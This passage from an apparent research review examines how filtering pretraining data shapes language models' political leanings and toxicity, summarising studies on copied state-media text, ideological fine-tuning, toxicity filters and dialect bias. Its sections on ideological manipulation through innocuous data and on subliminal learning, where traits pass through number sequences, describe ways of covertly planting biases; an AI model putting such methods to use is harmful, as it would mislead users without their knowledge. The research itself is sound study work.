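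Reports of what Talkie "thinks" need similar caution. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Such answers reflect a mixture of missing facts, period attitudes and chance. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studied people who talked to such a model. Before the conversation, 61.2% of participants thought that morality was lower today than a hundred years ago. After talking to a model with a 1930 cutoff, 40.5% did, a bigger fall than among people who talked to a modern model. Such a model's answers can apparently change users' beliefs, but the experiment didn't measure the model's own stances.

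Post-training makes those stances harder to study. Talkie's developers post-trained it on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a language model to judge its answers. Luo and colleagues argue that feedback from a modern AI reintroduces modern habits. For TypewriterLM, they limited each example answer to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". A little modern influence could still get in, because Claude wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples.

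Researchers could still test opinions directly by asking the base models of Talkie and its web-trained counterpart about issues that people argued over both before 1931 and now, such as tariffs or immigration. Because the models are otherwise nearly the same, a difference in their answers would show how much the choice of corpus matters. It couldn't show which source was responsible, because the two corpora differ in almost every source.

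## Why can a viewpoint survive the removal of its source?

Removing a source may change a model's opinions very little, because the same viewpoint can reach the model through other text. Other websites may have copied the source's wording. A model may also infer the viewpoint from related opinions and tastes, much as a person who hears a stranger praise country music and complain about regulators might guess how the stranger votes. One large study found extensive copying in a real corpus. The evidence that models infer viewpoints this way comes from small experiments on finished models and is harder to apply to pretraining.

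### Copies on other websites

Copying from Chinese state media is unusually easy to measure because researchers have the original wording. Waight and colleagues, who also ran the continued-pretraining experiment with government-scripted news, searched for copied text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. They compared all 189 million of its Chinese-language documents with about 423,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that spreads officially approved content.

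The comparison breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. Two documents score 0 if they share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, setting the threshold this low because web pages also contain advertisements and other unrelated text. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs of matched documents. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

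About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, compared with only 0.13% that matched an article from Chinese Wikipedia by the same method. Matches were much more common in documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, where the share ranged from 3.3% to about 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The copied wording is therefore most common on the subjects where it is most likely to affect a model's political answers.

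### What would a blocklist miss?

Blocking government and news websites would miss most of this text. Waight and colleagues compiled a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites and added the government's web domain. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from these addresses, so blocking them all would miss about 2.7 million documents.

The blocklist would also remove 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, because these sites publish a great deal of other text. Since the whole corpus shrinks, the share of matched documents falls only slightly:

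1.64% × (1 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.0764) ≈ 1.56%

Only about 2.6% of the deleted documents would be matches. For every document with state-coordinated wording, the developer would lose about 37 others.

These figures are approximate because they leave out documents without usable web addresses, and the list probably misses some government and news sites. A longer list would catch more documents, but no plausible list of state media would catch them all. The ten domains with the most matches include the websites of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. Even the top domain supplied only 4,059 matched documents, about 0.13% of the total.

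Deduplication doesn't solve the problem either, since CulturaX's creators had already removed duplicates. Most of the matched documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many are pages that combine unrelated pieces of text.

Waight and colleagues think that reprinted scripts explain only some of the matches, and that the more common cause is the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet. This makes the 1.64% harder to interpret, because the method compares only wording, so a page that quotes a slogan to criticise it could also count as a match.

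The copied wording has probably reached commercial models too. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave the first ten words of each to five GPT and Claude models. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Some of this text seems to have passed through whatever filters OpenAI and Anthropic used.

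Scripted news is an extreme case because the government distributes it for republication. Few people have a reason to reprint Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, so a blocklist would probably remove a much larger share of its text. If the blocklist caught only 12%, the average stance would barely change, as with the leaky filter in the four-source example.

A developer could estimate the problem before training by comparing an archive of Fencepost with the rest of the corpus in the same way. Deleting the matching pages would remove copied paragraphs, including the newspaper's reprint of the essay on grazing fees, but would leave pages that make the same argument in different words.

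### Inferring one opinion from another

Opinions tend to occur together, and a model can use one to predict another. Suppose 70% of ranchers favour the transfer of federal land to the states, compared with 30% of other people, and that ranchers write 5% of the posts in a corpus. Without any information about the author, the best estimate of the chance that a post's author favours the transfer is

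0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.32

Now suppose a post about mending a water pump uses vocabulary that makes it 90% likely that a rancher wrote it. The estimate rises to

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The post doesn't mention federal land. A language model is likely to learn many such connections during pretraining because they help predict how a text continues.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether partisan training on one topic changes a model's answers on others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which means they gave the finished models a short round of further training. Each training set had about 1,000 partisan answers on one topic, and the researchers removed questions that also touched on the study's other topics. The models' answers on those other topics still usually shifted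 in the same political direction. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science.

A small amount of training text sometimes shifted a model's political leaning on a different topic. Training Llama-2-7B on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its immigration score from roughly neutral to about −0.7, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The same number of right-leaning answers hardly changed that score.

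However, GPT-4 had written these answers to be recognisably left-leaning or right-leaning, even though they didn't name a political side. A filter for political opinions would probably catch most of them, but it would have more trouble with text that few readers would think of as partisan.

### Economics answers without parties or politicians

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested text of this kind. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 write three answers to each: a right-leaning one that emphasised market efficiency and the costs of regulation, a left-leaning one that emphasised market failures and inequality, and a balanced one. On the best tax base, for instance, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and high incomes. They told Claude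 to avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and partisan buzzwords. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

Questions about subjects missing from the training answers, such as criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste, tested how broad the effect was. A judge model scored each of the models' answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift in each category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's, so a negative number means a move to the right.

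They repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. For GPT-4.1, they also mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as programming. The table shows the average shifts on broadly the same subjects.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.06 |
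| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Right-leaning economics, half neutral data | −0.02 | not tested |
| Left-leaning economics, half neutral data | +0.10 | not tested |

For GPT-4.1, both partisan versions produced a significant shift in all ten ideological categories. The right-leaning version moved answers about criminal justice by −0.32 and answers about food and drink by −0.11. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by 0.05 or less. Judges from three other model families gave similar results, as did a test without a judge, in which the models chose between two prepared answers.

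The balanced version also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Compared with the balanced model instead of the original, the right-leaning model's shift is only −0.15 and the left-leaning model's is +0.25. The balanced answers moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the small rightward shift from the right-leaning answers is no evidence that Gemma picked up a right-wing outlook. Gemma's leftward shift is more convincing, since the balanced control moved the model in the opposite direction.

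The Political Compass Test results call for similar caution. GPT-4.1's economic score rose from −8.4 to −4.0 after training on the right-leaning answers, and to −3.5 after training on the balanced ones. Some of the rightward movement evidently came from training on economics answers of any kind. Perhaps this training taught the model to discuss trade-offs where it had previously given a left-leaning answer.

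Graham and colleagues got their most alarming results when they asked leading questions on subjects such as race science and scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The right-leaning model averaged 0.28 on the right-wing questions, compared with 0.09 for the original model. But the balanced model, which served as the control, also scored 0.28, so the increase may reflect a general weakening of the model's safety training.

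### Country music, tone and human writing

The study's music experiment used even less political material. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about musical taste, with one set expressing a preference for country music and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. The country set moved the model from the left-libertarian corner of the Political Compass (−8.4, −8.1) to the right-authoritarian quadrant (3.4, 6.1). On a German voting advice application, the original model's answers most closely matched the positions of the Greens, while the country-music model's answers most closely matched those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag.

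These answers don't mention parties or policies, but they do contain social cues. For example, one recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", and a person might guess the speaker's politics from that phrase.

Tone can influence a model's views independently of content. In another experiment, Claude wrote accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine while keeping the facts. GPT-4.1 became much more sympathetic to alternative medicine after training on the rewritten answers, and slightly less sympathetic after training on the originals. In the economics experiment, rewriting the academic answers in a plain, friendly style reduced the average shifts to −0.13 and +0.16, although the arguments stayed the same. A filter that examined only a document's claims would miss these cues.

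Claude wrote most of the training text and may have exaggerated each style, so Graham and colleagues also used explanatory pages by American think tanks, with 147 questions and answers from right-leaning organisations and 92 from left-leaning ones. The average shifts were smaller, at −0.07 and +0.11, but in the expected directions. This shows that human writing can produce the effect, but because the text was openly about policy, it doesn't show that human writing without explicit politics can do so.

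### Did the models already have these associations?

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. Any shift would then have to come from associations the model had already learned.

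On new economics questions, the prompt shifted answers by most of the amount that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples shifted them by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and the left-leaning examples by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other subjects, the left-leaning examples still shifted answers by about 0.15, but the right-leaning ones had almost no effect on average.

GPT-4.1 already connected left-leaning economics with left-leaning views on other subjects. The equivalent connection on the right was either weaker or harder to bring out with a prompt, perhaps because post-training had discouraged such answers. The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting isn't quite even, because fine-tuning used 200 examples and went through them four times, so some of its advantage may come from the larger amount of text.

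It is also unclear what the models learned from the answers. Graham and colleagues suggest that a model infers what kind of person would write them, then answers other questions as that person would. But some of the effect may be a shallow association between words. The model trained on left-leaning economics also chose a literal left turn over a right turn in 64% of cases, compared with 55% for the original model.

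### When the expected shift doesn't appear

Training a model on a cultural cue does not always give it the politics usually associated with that cue. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One was trained on 99 examples with teams from the American South, and the other on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

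Before the experiment, Terry registered nine questions asking the models to rate from 0 to 9 how much they supported things such as abortion, immigration and each of the two main parties, or how big a problem they considered climate change. The original model gave the same number at least 95% of the time on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models gave more varied answers, and on some questions their typical answer moved by several points. For example, they often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the original model gave 5.

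Contrary to the prediction, the two models resembled each other on most questions, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since every training example expressed one, or may have become less coherent. When Terry prompted them to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes gave contradictory or nonsensical answers, such as the coastal model's explanation for one rating on abortion: "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

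The contrast with the music experiment may be due to the amount of information in each answer. You can infer little about a person from the name of the team they support, while even a short answer about music can include a reason or a value judgement. The studies also used different models and training settings, so this explanation is only a guess.

Terry's result shows why this kind of experiment needs two opposing training sets. With only the southern model, a researcher could have concluded from its support for gun rights that southern teams had made it conservative.

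### Traits in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

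No content filter could detect a preference for cats in a list of numbers. If political leanings spread in the same way, even a perfect filter for political text would not stop them.

However, the effect occurs only under narrow conditions. The student normally starts from the same model as the teacher, and Graham and colleagues had Claude write the answers for GPT-4.1 partly to rule out a same-model effect. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It varied greatly with the size of the add-on, called its rank. When they tested a preference for wolves, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% of answers in the original model to 50% at rank 32 but only 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

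It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt changed. At rank 32, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50% to 13% when the researchers tested the student without the prompt it had during training.

Ordinary pretraining meets few of these conditions. It trains all of a model's parameters, mostly on text by people and other models, so subliminal learning gives little reason to expect a removed viewpoint to survive pretraining. Subliminal learning could matter more in post-training, when developers train a model on examples that a copy of the same model wrote. Earlier researchers found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public, so LoRA may not explain every case.

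Terry's experiment and the Gemma replication also used LoRA. Nobody has established whether their results depend on it in the same way.

### What a political filter leaves behind

A filter that searched for party names, politicians and slogans would keep all 200 economics answers. A classifier for political lean might also keep many of the music answers. When Graham and colleagues had six models score those answers on a left-right scale, the models often rated them neutral. When the models rated an answer left or right, the rating matched the researchers' label 91% of the time. This suggests that the answers carried a political cue, but it was often too weak to produce a political label.

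Suppose a developer deletes every Fencepost post that takes a position on federal land but keeps the threads about water pumps and cattle prices. Those threads still contain clues about who wrote them. The clues can affect an answer about federal land only if the model also learns what such people think about it. It could learn that from newspaper reports about ranchers' protests or from the libertarian magazine. In that case, the developer has removed the forum's arguments but not the information that ranchers tend to favour the transfer.

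If the developer removed discussion of federal land from the whole corpus, the connection between ranching and support for the transfer would become harder to learn. In the earlier calculation, the estimate rose from 32% to 66% only because the model had learned that 70% of ranchers and 30% of other people favour the transfer. Without text that shows this difference, a mention of a water pump would give the model much less basis for changing its estimate. The model might still infer ranchers' position on the transfer from their views on taxes or hunting.

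The fine-tuning experiments provide limited evidence about filtering a pretraining corpus, because GPT-4.1 had already been trained on a vast amount of political text before fine-tuning. A hint about economics or music could therefore bring out connections it had learned earlier. A model trained from the start on a filtered corpus might have fewer of these connections.

The two kinds of training also differ in whose opinions the text appears to express. In fine-tuning, every example is an answer by the assistant, so 100 answers praising country music describe the assistant's taste. In pretraining, the same 100 answers would be the opinions of a few people among millions. They could teach the model more about country fans without making it answer like one.

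Pretraining would also dilute the cues. Adding an equal amount of neutral text removed most of the rightward shift in GPT-4.1 and half of the leftward one. Chen and colleagues found that partisan text still had an effect under heavier dilution. Their 1,000 partisan answers shifted Llama-2-7B substantially even when mixed with about 50 times as many general examples. One possible reason is that these answers were more openly partisan than the text used with GPT-4.1. If so, the faint cues that pass a political filter would be easier to dilute than the text it removes. But the studies used different models and amounts of text, and even a ratio of 1 to 50 is far higher than a single forum's share of a pretraining corpus.

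## What else changes when toxic text is filtered out?

Toxicity filters remove text for its tone rather than its opinions, but researchers have studied their side effects more closely than those of any political filter. Filtering makes a model's output less toxic, but it also tends to make the model worse at recognising toxic language and can make toxic behaviour harder to correct later.

### From score to removal

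Toxicity filters delete documents based on a score that reflects the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic, not how severe it is. A document that scores 0.7 on the Perspective API is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily nastier. The API's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose.

Filtering at lower toxicity thresholds deletes a lot of harmless text. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on versions of it filtered at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, but only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely toxic than not according to the classifier. Fewer than 1% of the deleted documents therefore scored that high.

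The researchers measured toxic output with 100,000 text openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a standard test. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and the table shows how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5. It also shows each model's loss, or prediction error, on documents that scored below 0.1 (harmless) and on those that scored 0.5 or more (toxic).

| Documents removed | Toxic output, toxic openings | Toxic output, harmless openings | Loss on harmless text | Loss on toxic text |
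|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 15% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 43% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 78% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Even the mildest filter made the model much worse at predicting toxic text while barely affecting its predictions of other text. A general loss of ability doesn't fully explain this, because the most heavily filtered model was better at predicting harmless text than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, yet far worse at predicting toxic text. The smaller model had a loss of 2.55 on harmless text and 2.91 on toxic text.

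Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong filtering, they judged as harmless most of the continuations that the Perspective classifier still scored above 0.75 for toxicity. A developer who keeps tightening the filter may mostly remove text that the classifier wrongly flags, much of which mentions identity groups.

### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on a smaller corpus repeated each document more often.

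The researchers measured toxic output by giving the models openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and prompts about gender, race and religion. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive language and checked how well it distinguished such language from harmless text. They also tested the models on a broad collection of question-answering datasets. The table shows percentage changes compared with unfiltered C4.

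| Text removed | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

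The strictest filter halved toxic output and lowered recognition of toxicity by about 5%. On the Pile, the same threshold lowered toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%. The model that recognised toxicity best was the one whose developers had removed the passages that were least toxic.

Most of the fall in recognition on C4 came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The strictest filter lowered the scores on its two test sets from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, but lowered the score on each of the other two tests by less than 2 points. Perhaps a model needs to train on more abusive text to recognise the disguised kind. The labelled examples evidently didn't make up for what was missing from pretraining.

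The smaller changes are less certain because Longpre and colleagues trained most versions only once. Their two published sets of scores for unfiltered C4 have almost identical averages but differ by up to 1.9 points on a single recognition test.

They suggest that having less text may explain some of the damage to question answering. It can't explain all of it, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved both question answering and recognition.

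### Why did quality filtering increase toxicity?

That quality filter favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. At every threshold, it raised toxic output, by 7% to 11%.

This is partly because well-written text can be rude. Books in the Pile had high quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content. In general, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones. A filter that selects well-written text may therefore keep a novel full of swearing and remove a polite but poorly written forum post.

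This doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score misses something important. The size of the increase is uncertain because the model trained on unfiltered C4 has two different scores on the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4 in one set of results and 3.9 in the other. At one threshold, using the higher score would shrink the increase from 10.4% to about 5%.

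The same study removed groups of sources from the Pile, one group at a time. Without books, which made up 7% of the corpus, toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Without Wikipedia, which made up 2%, toxic output rose by 4.2%. The simple averaging model predicts the direction of both changes in toxic output, but not the size of the increase. Even if Wikipedia contained no toxic text, removing it would raise the average toxicity of the remaining text by only about 2%. Either Wikipedia has more influence than its size suggests, or chance accounts for some of the increase.

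When one source was removed, others sometimes made up for it. The model trained without academic papers did no worse on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered scores on those questions by 5.9%. The researchers think that web pages and books cover much of the same academic material. But removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, so the rest of the corpus replaced more specialised text less well. If the same is true of forums, a model trained without Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, might lose little general knowledge of farming but much of what it would have known about grazing permits.

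### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

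Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, but a network has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over every other concept j

Here v_i is a unit vector in the concept's direction. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 patterns but only four dimensions, patterns with little training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding data reduced the difference. If the same happens with toxicity in a heavily filtered corpus, suppressing toxicity could damage unrelated concepts that share its direction.

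Li and colleagues examined the language models with probes, simple classifiers used to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words, to separate toxic from harmless texts in the ToxiGen dataset. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, a small but statistically significant difference. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

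Next, they tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. Another was preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and a higher loss means the correction did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

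| Correction | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
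| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without correction, but less toxic when the same correction was applied to both, whichever correction was used. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

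The steering results are less impressive when the models are compared at similar loss. Medium steering left the 4chan model with a loss of 2.85, and strong steering left the C4 model with 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 compared with 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen, which may be why steering worked better on that test. Preference training gives stronger support for the hypothesis, because it made the 4chan model much less toxic on both tests with almost no difference in loss.

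The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. They used only 200 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

The 10% figure may not apply to other models. C4 contains unusually little toxic text, so adding more could help less in a corpus that already has plenty. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Still, their result resembles one from *Alignment Pretraining*, where post-training worked better on the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs than on the one trained without most discussion of AI.

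### Learning a subculture's language

A developer who deletes the Fencepost forum also deletes examples from which a model could learn how ranchers talk, including which insults are friendly and which are meant to hurt. The libertarian magazine may contain the same arguments for transferring federal land, but it won't help a model understand the forum's jokes.

Even harmless text from the same forum may be a poor replacement for toxic text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) repeated the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining, with about 5% of the text replaced by Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. When they used only the harmless sentences from those documents, the model became no better at recognising toxicity. When they included the toxic sentences, recognition improved, but the model also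 produced more toxic text.

They then let the model read the toxic sentences without training it to predict them. They still trained it to predict the harmless words that followed, which is easier if it learns what the toxic ones mean. This version recognised toxicity better than the model trained normally on all the text, and showed little of that model's increase in toxic output. A similar method could help a model understand Fencepost's rant without learning to write one. But if the replies politely agree with the rant, the model would still be trained to predict them and could pick up their stance.

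Models can sometimes still recognize the kind of text that was filtered out of their training data. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining and found that their models could still reliably tell it from other text. Medical text may be easier to recognize than toxic text, since medical writing has a distinctive vocabulary, while the same word can be an insult or a joke. They also found that deleting individual tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the removed subject, and that deleting whole documents worked less well. How much filtering harms later control of a model may therefore depend on how the filter removes text as well as on what it removes.

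### The case for filtering

The benefit Li and colleagues found depends on somebody correcting the model afterwards. Before correction, their 4chan model scored about 15 points higher for toxicity on RTP than the C4 model. If a developer releases a base model without further training, users get the more toxic version.

Later correction can also fail. Arnett and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model can check what goes in and out, but the developer of a downloadable model can't place a filter between it and the user. They therefore argue that safety work on open models should begin with the training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that further training on other text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that they could still write it when given toxic prompts. The paper suggests that toxic examples may be especially hard for a model to unlearn.

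More recent evidence also favours acting early. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that uses influence functions to find the tokens that contribute most to toxic behaviour, then suppresses their effect during training. The method reduced the toxicity of output up to tenfold compared with uncorrected models, and up to threefold compared with established methods such as preference training. But it changes what the model learns from particular tokens instead of deleting documents, so its success doesn't show that a document filter would work as well.

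Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how models will be used. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text over clean output during pretraining, because they can reduce toxic output later. That makes sense for a model that will moderate comments after careful post-training, but less so for one that anyone can download and modify.

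Rewriting toxic text is a compromise between keeping it and removing it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite messages from 100,000 threads on 4chan's politics board, aiming to remove the abuse and keep the useful information. A rewritten Fencepost rant might keep its complaint about grazing fees, but a model trained on it would learn little about how angry ranchers write.

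### Does toxicity filtering change political opinions?

No published study appears to have measured a model's political opinions before and after toxicity filtering. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result. It made models less toxic by training them on generated text. To produce this text, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text to which the original model assigned a much higher probability than the toxic copy did. Further training on this text reduced the share of prompts for which Llama 2 7B produced toxic output from 58% to 29%.

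A classifier labelled 51% of ordinary GPT-2 text as left-leaning and 23% as right-leaning, compared with 45% and 30% of the detoxifying text. Lu and colleagues suggest that their method could help make a model's output more politically balanced. But they measured the political leaning of the training text, not of the models trained on it, and they used a classifier designed for news articles. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that text with less hate speech must lean further left.

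Removing toxic text still leaves plenty of material that can influence opinions, as *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* showed with partisan corpora. The paper warns that filtering to remedy political bias risks censorship and excluding some people from political participation.

The models that Li and colleagues trained could provide a more direct test, because they differ mainly in how much of their training data came from one political forum on 4chan. Researchers could ask each model about immigration, taxes and other policies, then check whether the answers move towards the forum's views as the share of 4chan text rises. Even the smallest share, 5%, is far more than a single forum would supply in an ordinary web crawl, so if the answers did not move, the amount in an ordinary crawl would probably not move them either.

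## Whose dialects and identities do filters remove?

Filters for abusive or badly written text can delete far more from some groups than from others, even when nobody intends it. They may delete text written by members of a group, or text by anyone who mentions the group. Neither loss is proof that a model trained on the remaining text will adopt other groups' views.

Much of the research concerns African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans use. In this variety, "He be driving" describes a habit, and "He at home" is a complete sentence.

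### Words without context

The word list used to filter C4 was originally created to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identities they searched for, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations. They read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the developers wanted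 to exclude, but the list also removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

The researchers labelled pages by dialect with a classifier based on 60 million tweets and census data from the places where people posted them. The word list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes slurs that members of a group also use among themselves without hostility, and the filter applies regardless of who is speaking.

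### How annotators' judgements get into a filter

Toxicity classifiers can take context into account, but they learn from texts that people have labelled. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Annotators in the study were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was in this dialect, so some of the original labels probably came from people misjudging unfamiliar language. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

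Annotators' politics can also affect which text a filter removes. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who were more conservative, or who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels could remove more text by Black writers, and keep more anti-Black text, than one trained on labels from more liberal annotators.

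Biased labels can also damage a model when developers use them to make it less toxic after pretraining. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2. The method closest to filtering a corpus trained the model further on comments labelled non-toxic. The others steered the model's output or chose the least toxic of several outputs.

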